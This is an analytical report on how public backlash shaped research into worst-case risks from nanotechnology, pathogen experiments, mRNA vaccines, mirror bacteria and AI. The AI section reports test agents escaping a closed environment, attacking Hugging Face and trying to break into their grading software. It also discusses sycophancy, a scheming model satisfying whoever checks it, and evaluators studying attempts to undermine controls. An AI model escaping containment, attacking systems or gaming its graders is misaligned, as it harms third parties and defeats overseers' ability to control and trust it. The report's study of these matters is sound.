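The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) was the best independent assessment. Congress had asked only about self-assembly, but the committee chose to consider more ambitious manufacturing as well. It concluded that self-assembly works for materials and simple devices but has no way to correct mistakes. If one join in a million goes wrong, a product with 1,000 joins will nearly always be perfect, but one with ten million will have about ten faults.

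The committee was less certain about Drexler's proposal. His calculations used accepted science, but nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas in an experiment, and the necessary tools did not exist. A computer model may show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it. The committee wrote that the speed, error rates and efficiency such systems might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It compared this kind of work to a Russian's 1903 study of space travel by rocket, which proved far-sighted, and to current studies of space elevators, which nobody has built.

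Drexler welcomed the review as a milestone. The committee considered his ideas worth discussing but did not endorse his predictions. It recommended funding researchers who could connect the theory with reality through experiments, which was a sensible way to test both Drexler's claims and Smalley's.

Each explanation is probably right about a different decision. Funders had good reasons to spend little on accidental grey goo. They had much weaker reasons to avoid studying whether molecular manufacturing was possible at all, because the answer would also affect how seriously to take the risk of new weapons. In 2005, 1% of the federal nanotechnology budget would have provided $12 million for experiments. Nobody has since built Drexler's desktop factory, as Smalley would have expected, but one would also expect that result in a field that received very little money.

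The expected backlash changed which risks a respectable scientist could discuss. It helped people like Colvin argue for toxicology, and it gave the leaders of the American programme a reason to keep their distance from Drexler. Nanoparticle research did not take money from research on the worst case, because the programme had not funded molecular manufacturing. The officials who narrowed the agenda were responding to newspaper headlines and to their memory of the revolt against GM crops. The public had not yet formed much of an opinion, and four in five Britons could not say what nanotechnology was. No revolt on that scale followed.

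## What have disputes over pathogen research done to biosafety and pandemic preparedness?

People who oppose certain experiments on viruses usually say they fear that a virus will escape from a laboratory and start a pandemic. If public alarm can ever lead to research on a worst-case outcome, it should do so here, because people already fear the disaster itself, rather than a local nuisance that someone would first have to connect to it.

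The disputes are mostly about gain-of-function research, which alters a germ so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new species. Researchers usually do this to learn how the germ might evolve and how to defend against it.

### Two pauses

The controversy began in 2011, when scientists announced that they had made a bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. In January 2012 flu researchers around the world agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the American government published new rules for research on bird flu and other dangerous germs in February 2013, a month after the work resumed.

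A series of accidents reopened the dispute in 2014. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent out a supposedly harmless flu sample that was contaminated with a dangerous strain. Another CDC laboratory failed to kill its anthrax bacteria properly and exposed 75 employees, none of whom fell ill. Then someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government cold room. On 17 October the White House stopped new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. Scientific American attributed the abrupt decision to lobbying by scientists who opposed the research or wanted an independent look at its risks.

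Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that the pause affected 21 projects, 10 of which the NIH later exempted. NIH director Francis Collins called the other 11 "probably obsolete" when the pause ended in December 2017, and Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports that their scientists would probably have to reapply from the beginning. A three-year pause can therefore end a project without anyone deciding it was too dangerous.

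A review system replaced the pause. Senior officials at the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the NIH, would examine proposals to create "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". Applicants had to show that no safer method could answer their question equally well. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a longtime critic, objected that the rules did not require the benefits to outweigh the risks. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called the system "a small step forward", but he thought it should reject these experiments and would have preferred to extend the pause to privately funded work. Few projects reached the reviewers, who had examined only three by early 2023.

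### A risk study without accident data

During the pause, the NIH hired the company Gryphon Scientific to compare the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research. Officials wanted to know the absolute risk, such as the chance per year that a laboratory would cause an outbreak. Gryphon could estimate only relative risk, meaning how much more dangerous one experiment was than another. Ritterson and Casagrande, two of its scientists, explained why in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017).

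They concluded that human error caused most of the risk. In one of their scenarios, a worker was about 30 times as likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm as the exhaust fan was to fail. But hardly anyone had measured how often laboratory workers make mistakes. The only direct source they found was a study of veterinary technicians in Minnesota who had been bitten by animals. For everything else they borrowed error rates from other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power, where researchers had studied human mistakes for decades.

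The United States also had no complete system for recording accidents or near misses in high-containment laboratories, and nobody knew how many such laboratories there were. Ritterson and Casagrande compared this with aviation. In 1974 an airliner crashed near Washington, killing 92 people. Another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake a few weeks earlier, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. The government then created a system that let crews report errors without being punished.

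The missing numbers affected the policy debate, because people who agree that altered flu is riskier than ordinary flu can still disagree about whether to expect an accident once in a thousand years or within twenty. NSABB, the federal advisory board, used the study in its *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), which concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function experiments needed extra oversight. It also recommended a national database of accidents and near misses. The White House guidance of January 2017 did not take up the database recommendation.

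### After COVID-19

Before the pandemic, the dispute took place mostly in journals and government offices, as The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* describes. COVID-19 made it partisan. The first known cases were in Wuhan, a Chinese city whose virology institute studied bat coronaviruses, partly with American money. Many virologists think the virus spread from animals at a market, while others suspect a laboratory accident. In January 2025, the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, but with low confidence. China has not released records that might help settle the question.

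Lipsitch had wanted stricter oversight for years, but he worried about the new attention, telling Zimmer and Gorman (2021) that the argument over Wuhan would "make it harder to get back to a serious debate". The argument was also affecting research by 2023, when the New York Times reported that funding was drying up for scientists who collected or altered dangerous pathogens. Some of those scientists were doing experiments that critics considered reckless, but others were looking for new viruses in the wild. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson discusses the article in *Chilly New York times*, which he wrote for a group that campaigns against gain-of-function research.

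The Biden administration published a new oversight policy in May 2024 and gave universities a year to prepare. The policy extended special review to more experiments, though fewer than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists would have covered, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024), but complained mainly that the public would learn too little about the risky projects.

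The policy never properly took effect. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to start, President Trump signed an executive order that replaced it and told agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research". Think Global Health's *Gain of Fiction* says the change wasted hundreds of hours of work by biosafety officers and scientists. In June the NIH announced that, unlike in 2014, it would accept no requests for exceptions.

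The order called for a replacement policy within months, but the deadline passed without one, which disappointed the order's supporters. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had briefly advised the NIH on the new rules, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. For more than a year, American scientists were under a broadly defined ban with no settled procedure for deciding what it covered.

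The U.S. government issued the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research with any of seven outcomes, such as making a germ more contagious or resistant to treatment, if the result could seriously harm society. A single new board will review borderline proposals. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Earlier policies relied partly on lists of named germs, but this one applies to any germ that could cause enough harm.

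Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the administration wanted a clear line between high-risk research and the rest. Lipsitch doubts that the policy draws one, and told reporters that officials could apply it in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive". The suspensions since 2025 give some reason for concern. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy, counts 40 suspended projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so it is an unlikely source of a sudden new pandemic. But it kills more than a million people a year, so delays to this research could lead to more deaths.

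| Halt | Who ordered it | What stopped | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2013 | Flu researchers, voluntarily | Work on making bird flu more contagious | None needed |
| 2014 to 2017 | White House | 21 projects | 10 |
| From May 2025 | President Trump | 40 projects | None accepted |

The policy gave agencies until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance and research institutions until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspensions continue until the guidance and the review board are both in place. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) told scientists with suspended projects to wait for the agency's own rules. The ban still does not apply to private companies that take no federal money, although officials are considering new laws to cover them.

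### Little money for studying accidents

None of these halts led to a large research programme on how laboratory accidents happen. In 2017 Ritterson and Casagrande found little federal spending on the subject. They proposed spending $5 million a year, about 0.1 per cent of the budget of the NIH's infectious disease institute. The government was then spending more than $1 billion a year on the agencies that oversee nuclear safety and investigate chemical accidents. Gronvall (2017), in *A Biosafety Agenda to Spur Biotechnology Development and Prevent Accidents*, made a similar request and listed basic open questions, such as which protective equipment works best and how to teach safe habits.

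Two years later, in CSIS's *Federal Funding for Biosafety Research Is Critically Needed*, Casagrande asked for $10 million a year, arguing that the lack of money had kept a research community from forming. In *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2023), Haines and Gronvall reviewed the 33 reforms that two expert committees recommended after the 2014 accidents. They found that the government had ignored 6 and only partly carried out 11. It had created neither the applied research programme nor the no-fault system for reporting accidents.

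COVID-19 led to plans for biosafety research. NSTC's *Evidence-Based Laboratory Biorisk Management S&T Roadmap* (2022), from the White House's science council, aimed to identify research gaps. *The Biosafety Research Road Map*, an international project that included the World Health Organization, looked for evidence behind common safety practices and found little for some of them. These roadmaps did not themselves fund experiments, and in 2024 an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists still described the frequency of accidents as unknown.

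The NIH has since funded the project behind *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (Gillum and Vogel, 2026), a white paper on raising the status of biosafety work. There is no public figure for total American spending on accident research, so nobody can rule out that it has grown. However, the repeated complaints over about seven years, from people on different sides of the gain-of-function dispute, suggest that it stayed small.

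The contrast with nuclear power is striking because the feared laboratory accident could kill far more people than a reactor accident. One likely reason for the contrast is that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had its own research office and had to decide whether each reactor was safe, while the NIH mainly funds biology. Like the old Atomic Energy Commission, the NIH both promotes a field and oversees its safety. The new review board will be more independent, but its job is to judge proposals. The 2026 policy requires training, record-keeping and penalties, but does not order any research on accidents.

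The focus of the dispute probably matters as well, since politicians and campaigners have mostly fought about which experiments to permit. A ban settles that question without anyone having to learn how often spills happen. It also allows ordinary work with natural pathogens to continue, and accidents can happen there too. When the policy came out, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research. ASM represents the scientists who would receive that money, but critics of gain-of-function research have also asked for better safety data.

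Public anger can also make the data harder to collect. Ritterson and Casagrande found that institutions hesitated to share accident reports after a series of critical articles in USA Today. The 2026 policy makes the decision to report more consequential, because a scientist who unexpectedly produces a banned result must stop work and report it within 24 hours. Scientists who fail to report can lose their funding, which encourages honesty, but reporting ends the experiment, so their choice is much harder than the one pilots face when they report a near miss.

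A separate NIH proposal could add more to what is known about accidents. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes replacing the guidelines that grew out of the recombinant DNA controversy. Those guidelines cover only institutions that work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. The draft would also cover natural germs that cause human disease. According to NIH's summary of the changes (2026), institutions would have to report every incident in the two highest-security types of laboratory, including possible exposures. These reports could supply some of the numbers that Gryphon lacked, if the final policy keeps the requirement and someone pays researchers to analyse them.

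Gillum (2025), a biosafety officer for more than 30 years, writes that public interest after COVID-19 "set off a policy reaction". For laboratory safety, that reaction has so far consisted mainly of rules. The rules may still have reduced the risk. Stopping even one project that could have started a pandemic might be worth more than years of research on spills, but without accident data it is hard to say whether any of the suspended projects could have started one.

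### The mRNA cancellations

The pandemic also turned many Americans against mRNA vaccines, one of the main tools for fighting the next pandemic. These vaccines give the body's cells temporary instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus, so that the immune system learns to recognise it. Manufacturers can design one within days of learning a virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the first mRNA vaccine for COVID-19 eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's sequence.

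Opponents of mRNA vaccines objected to mandates, drug company profits and side effects. One side effect, heart inflammation, is real but rare. The American label lists about 27 cases per million doses in males aged 12 to 24. Other claims went much further, and in 2025 some Minnesota legislators introduced a bill that would have classed mRNA injections as weapons of mass destruction. Except to people who believe the vaccine is itself a catastrophe, these objections are minor compared with a flu pandemic that could kill millions.

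Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a prominent critic of vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025. The cancellations came in two steps:

- In May HHS ended its support for Moderna's mRNA vaccine against pandemic flu. The government had promised the company $176 million in July 2024 and another $590 million in January 2025, three days before Trump took office.
- In August HHS announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Some were proposals that had not yet become contracts, so the sum overstates what companies lost. A few projects near completion could continue.

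The department said in May that mRNA technology was under-tested. In August Kennedy said the data showed that these vaccines failed to protect effectively against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu, and that the money would go to "safer, broader vaccine platforms". The NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, gave a different reason in the Washington Post. He argued that the technology had lost the public's trust, and that a vaccine people refuse to take cannot protect them in an emergency.

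Kennedy's reason is the weaker one. Protection against COVID-19 infection faded within months, but the vaccines protected much better against severe illness and death, which matter most in a pandemic. In June 2025 Moderna reported a trial of its seasonal flu vaccine in about 40,000 people aged 50 and over. Recipients had about 27% fewer cases of flu than people given a standard vaccine.

Bhattacharya's reason is harder to dismiss, because a good vaccine can be useless if people don't trust it. His reason also makes the backlash grounds for cancelling the research. But many Americans did trust the technology, and more people would probably accept a vaccine if a deadly flu were spreading. A government can also develop a vaccine without requiring anyone to take it.

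Defenders of the cancellations can also point out that the United States has other flu vaccines. It had already ordered several million doses against bird flu from companies using older methods. In May 2025 HHS announced Generation Gold Standard, a $500 million programme to use whole killed viruses to develop vaccines that might protect against many strains. If these vaccines work, people could be vaccinated before a pandemic starts, and the speed of making new vaccines would matter less. Large companies can pay for some mRNA research themselves, and HHS said its decision did not affect other uses of mRNA.

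The weakness of this defence is timing. Most American flu vaccine is grown in chicken eggs, which takes about six months, and a severe bird flu could kill the hens. A vaccine against many strains would be better than either method, but scientists have been trying for decades to make one. Moderna's vaccine was much closer to use. In an early trial of about 300 adults, 98% had antibody levels three weeks after the second dose that are thought to be protective. Companies have little reason to pay for large trials of a vaccine that nobody will buy unless a pandemic happens, so governments usually have to.

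In December 2025 CEPI, an international fund for epidemic vaccines, replaced part of the lost funding by promising Moderna up to $54 million for a late-stage trial. That is less than a tenth of the cancelled $590 million award, which had also given the American government a right to buy doses.

The cancellation of the mRNA projects is probably the clearest case since 2000 covered here in which anger over side issues damaged protection against a catastrophe. The projects applied a proven technology to a known threat, and officials cancelled specific contracts, citing objections to the technology. Opponents of sterile seeds, by comparison, blocked a containment method that might never have worked. The role of the wider public in the mRNA cancellations is less certain. Kennedy had campaigned against vaccines long before COVID-19, and a different health secretary might have kept the contracts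 despite the same public mood. But Kennedy's views would have been much harder to turn into policy in 2019, before millions of voters shared some of them.

The same anger about COVID-19 therefore led the government to restrict research that might start a pandemic and to cancel vaccines that might help end one. Gigi Gronvall, the biosecurity expert who had asked for accident research, thinks even the research restrictions reflect muddled priorities. She argues in Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) that policymakers worry about experiments far less dangerous than viruses evolving in nature. Her comparison is fair for most experiments, though perhaps not for the few that aim to make a deadly virus contagious.

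By August 2026 the Trump administration was reviving some biosecurity work it had earlier cut, because officials feared that AI could help someone carry out a biological attack, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*.

### Mirror life

Scientists raised the danger of "mirror" bacteria before the public had heard of it. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and life on Earth uses only one form of each. In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would be reversed. Nobody has built one, and 38 scientists warned against doing so in the journal Science in December 2024.

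Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that limit the numbers of ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it either. If it could find enough food, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The scientists thought building one would take at least ten years, and published a technical report of about 300 pages with their reasoning. Some of them had hoped to make mirror cells themselves, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up that work.

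"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life," published in Science in 2024, asked funders not to support the creation of mirror bacteria. It supported continued research on individual mirror-image molecules, since some could make long-lasting drugs. In 2025, scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss which research should be restricted. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a moratorium.

Researchers have so far mostly reviewed existing knowledge. Scientists cannot test the whole danger without building the organism. The gene-splicing moratorium created a similar problem by stopping experiments that could have measured the hazards of gene splicing. Scientists can study parts of the danger more safely, for example by checking how immune cells respond to mirror-image molecules. Some scientists think a ban is premature, and Huxiu reports that no government had passed a law against the research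 by September 2026.

The warning has nevertheless produced restraint with very little conflict, partly because restraint required little sacrifice. No company depended on mirror bacteria, few laboratories were close to making them, and the scientists giving up the work were among those who understood it best. By contrast, gain-of-function researchers in 2012 already had results, grants and careers in the field. The mirror bacteria case therefore does not show that experts always do better when the public is not angry.

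Public anger also indirectly helped the warning about mirror life. The American funding ban of July 2026 exists because of the political fight over COVID-19 and laboratory leaks, which had nothing to do with mirror life. But the ban also covers mirror organisms, under a footnote that classifies creating them as making a germ more harmful. The scientists had a specific proposal ready when officials were writing the rules.

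## How has the backlash against AI changed AI safety research so far?

The backlash against AI is still growing, so its effects on safety research are harder to trace than those of the older disputes over crops and reactors, which have left archives and budget tables. AI itself also changed so much in 2026 that most changes in safety research could have several causes. The reasons companies and officials gave at the time are therefore important evidence, though they may not be the real ones.

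### Chatbots and teenagers

Anger about what chatbots do to vulnerable people has had the most visible effect on research. On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Adam started using the chatbot for homework and soon confided in it, according to *AI Company Rushed Safety Testing, Contributed to Teen's Death, Parents Allege*, in Daily Citizen, a publication of the Christian group Focus on the Family. His parents allege that OpenAI released the model he used without adequate testing.

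OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) came out the same day. The company had planned to wait for its next major update, but wrote that "recent heartbreaking cases" had made it important to publish sooner. It admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might first give a suicide hotline number but, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that a week later OpenAI promised parental controls and said it was sending some distressed users to a model that followed safety rules more consistently.

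More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians contributed to the research behind these changes by writing ideal answers for ChatGPT or rating its actual ones. In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported how often users showed signs of trouble, and how often two versions of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in test conversations designed to be difficult.

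| Problem | Users showing possible signs in a given week | Acceptable answers, August version | Acceptable answers, October version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal planning or self-harm | 0.15% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% | 97% |

These percentages are small, but ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, and 0.15% of 900 million is 1.35 million people. The improvement is harder to judge, because OpenAI wrote the tests and used automated grading. Clinicians who rated answers themselves agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, and they found a smaller improvement, 39% to 52% fewer bad answers than with an older model.

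The most lasting change may be to OpenAI's routine tests, because a standard test can stay in use after the public anger that led to it fades. The company already tested new models' answers about suicide and self-harm. It has now added other mental health emergencies and emotional reliance to the standard tests for future releases.

Seven more lawsuits arrived in November 2025, on the day OpenAI released proposals for protecting teenagers, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health* (2025). Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, publicly doubted whether the company had fixed the problems. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced new tests that simulate long conversations, which address the weakness the company had admitted the previous August. In the same post, OpenAI reported that a Californian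 court was combining the lawsuits into one proceeding, but it introduced that news with the word "separately".

Companies also began checking users' ages. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced a system that estimates from a person's behaviour whether they are under 18. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations in November 2025. The company was unusually direct about its motives, citing news reports and questions from regulators. In a clear case of backlash redirecting safety work, it also promised to fund a non-profit laboratory to study the safety of AI entertainment.

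Research on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear, began before the lawsuits. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published experiments on it in 2023. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after users complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. The company also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases. The Raines sued four months later, so the lawsuits probably added urgency to existing work.

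Sycophancy also connects everyday harms with the danger of losing control of AI. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and a model can earn a good rating by flattering someone instead of being right. Researchers who fear losing control worry about a more serious version, in which a highly capable model learns to satisfy whoever checks its work while doing something else. Research on flattery might therefore help with both problems, although making a scheming AI safe would take much more than making a chatbot less agreeable to a lonely teenager.

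### Did this work take staff or computing power from catastrophic risk?

OpenAI has broken up two teams that worked on catastrophic risk, and published accounts attribute neither decision to mental health research. The first was Superalignment, which OpenAI created in 2023 to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of its computing power. In May 2024, more than a year before the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI dissolved the team after both its leaders left. According to the legal affairs site Lawfare, one of them, Jan Leike, said the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

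The second was the Preparedness team, which assessed extreme risks from OpenAI's models. The company disbanded it in the summer of 2026 and divided its work among other groups, including those for cybersecurity and biological risks. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, which draws on reporting by the Financial Times, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying the change would bring safety and model development closer together. An unnamed source said there was anxiety inside the company that people were "not focused enough on the ball". OpenAI was then preparing to sell shares to the public and had fallen behind Anthropic in revenue.

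Both cases resemble the 1960s, when the Atomic Energy Commission took money from reactor safety tests to pay for a new kind of reactor. At OpenAI, too, the documented competition for resources was between safety research and AI development.

Tests for catastrophic risk also continued while OpenAI was working on mental health. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that before GPT-5's release in August 2025, outside groups tested whether the model could act alone for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory work in biology or carry out cyberattacks.

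Work on user wellbeing could still have crowded out some work on catastrophic risk without outsiders knowing, because companies do not usually publish how they divide their safety budgets. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, advertised for a new head of Preparedness and mentioned mental health alongside cybersecurity among the challenges. The new head would have had to divide their limited time between the two. But nobody has published evidence that OpenAI or its rivals moved people or computers from catastrophic risk to user wellbeing.

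### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

In November 2023, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to test the most advanced models. Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025.

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February. The government said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team, run jointly with the interior ministry, to work on criminal uses of AI, including fraud and child abuse images. The institute continued its work on the risk of losing control of AI. In July it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million, with several partners including Anthropic, for research on keeping advanced AI under human control.

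The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI continued to test models under voluntary agreements with companies. The announcement listed cybersecurity, biological weapons and chemical weapons as example risks, but did not list loss of control among them. CAISI also had to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI and resist burdensome foreign regulation. In March, Wired had reported that the institute's parent agency had stopped asking outside partners to work on "AI safety" or "AI fairness" and was instead asking them to reduce "ideological bias".

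The institutes dropped their work on bias and kept their work on weapons, the opposite of what we would expect if public anger over everyday harms had been crowding out catastrophic risk. Public backlash is also a poor explanation for the change because voters were still evenly divided about local data centres in August 2025, after both renamings. Both governments wanted to attract AI companies, and the American one was also responding to conservatives who thought earlier AI policy was a cover for left-wing censorship. That could count as a kind of backlash, but it was directed at the regulation of AI.

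The two institutes' names probably changed more than their tests did. In November 2025 OpenAI still listed both among the outside bodies it worked with. But a government can weaken a programme without ending it, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported in 2026 that CAISI was about to get another new director.

### Ninety-nine to one

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that companies could not cope with fifty sets of rules. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the ban to apply to states that wanted a share of new federal money for broadband and AI.

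The ban's opponents had little else in common. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, as did 17 Republican governors. Child safety groups feared losing laws on chatbots and deepfakes, musicians wanted to keep protections against AI copies of their voices, and trade unions worried about automated management. Some of President Trump's most prominent supporters disliked doing technology companies a favour. Groups worried about catastrophic risk also campaigned against the ban, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the New York Times that ten years was far too long.

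Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, decided the outcome. Her state, the home of the country music industry, had passed a law to protect singers' voices. At the end of June she agreed a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some laws on children and artists. Her allies thought the exemptions too weak, and she withdrew from the deal within about a day. She said the ban could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

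The margin overstates the opposition, because senators who had supported the ban, including Cruz, voted against it once they had clearly lost. At the time, California and New York were considering laws on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. If the ban had passed, they would have had to choose between enforcing such laws and receiving federal money. People who opposed the ban mainly to defend children and musicians therefore also helped to protect laws on catastrophic risk.

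That protection was fragile. The laws on catastrophic risk would have lost it if Blackburn had thought the exemptions for laws protecting children and artists were strong enough.

### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first of three state laws aimed mainly at the worst outcomes. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable chance that an advanced model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of these:

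- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or an act equivalent to a serious crime such as murder or theft, that an AI carries out without meaningful human oversight
- an AI that escapes the control of its developer or user

The main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a plan that explains how they test for and reduce catastrophic risks. They must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They must also summarize for the state the risks from models they use only inside the company, which outsiders would otherwise know little about. Employees who report dangers have legal protection.

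New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's law closely but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, and the state is creating an office to oversee them. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to "New York RAISE Act", a November 2026 article by The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of the largest developers, beginning in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI".

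None of the three is mainly a research programme, but each gives companies a reason to do research. A company cannot publish a plan for detecting an AI that evades control unless it has some way of detecting one. Illinois will also create steady paid work for auditors. The leading companies can no longer quietly abandon their plans, but the effect on research may be modest at first because they had published similar ones voluntarily since 2023.

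The idea for these laws came from people who already feared a catastrophe, before most Americans had an opinion about data centres. That weakens the case for treating the laws as the best example of spillover in the AI backlash, even though they arrived as public hostility to the industry was growing. Scott Wiener, the Californian senator who wrote SB 53, had proposed a stricter bill on the same subject in February 2024, with support from the Center for AI Safety, an organisation concerned with human extinction. Newsom vetoed that bill and asked a panel of experts for advice, and SB 53 grew out of their report.

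Anger over other harms may still have helped the bills pass. Most legislators are not specialists, and a vote against AI companies became easier to defend as the companies became less popular. There is little direct evidence that this happened with any of the three laws. The effect of that anger is clearer in the 2025 Senate vote, which left the states free to act.

California is also a small test of whether AI bills crowd each other out. The legislature passed SB 53 and SB 243 in the same session, and Newsom signed SB 243 two weeks after SB 53. SB 243 requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. At least in a large state with full-time legislators, there was room for a law on each kind of harm.

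### New attempts to override the states

Supporters of a federal ban on state AI laws soon tried again. In late 2025 Republican leaders in the House considered adding one to the annual defence bill, but gave up in early December. On 11 December President Trump ordered the justice department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same executive order, he threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous.

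An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress. The order exempted certain state laws from the bill, including laws on child safety and most laws on data centres, but it did not exempt laws on catastrophic risk.

The administration's response to the July defeat is some of the best evidence of how side issues and catastrophic risk interact in politics. The administration knew by then which state laws had determined defenders, and it offered to spare them. Parents and people living near data centres had made the laws they supported politically hard to attack. Because those laws were no longer at risk, a governor defending SB 53 against Congress could expect less help from these groups than in 2025.

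No bill to override state AI laws had passed by early December 2026. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months preparing one, and Transformer reported that Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, had refused to co-sponsor it. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which would also have overridden some state laws. After safety advocates complained, Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's October article "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash". California's law remained in force, and New York had begun registering companies.

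### Letting evaluators inside

The largest change in access for safety researchers came in the autumn of 2026, after an accident that summer. OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, when the agents escaped from a closed environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Nobody had asked them to attack anyone. They also tried to break into the software that was grading their performance.

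In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed in September that companies slow the development of more capable models, and promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. He wanted to slow down because AI was rapidly speeding up AI research and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misbehaving agents could do. He feared that a more capable group might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. Altman made a similar promise about evaluators on 12 September.

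At the end of the month, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming series of AI safety failures so far.

The agreements followed quickly. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, had started working at the company. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups.

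| Evaluator | Company | Arrangement | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Continuing, with employee-like access | Risks from Anthropic's models, starting with how much they speed up its research |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them |
| METR | OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, and the systems that monitor models |
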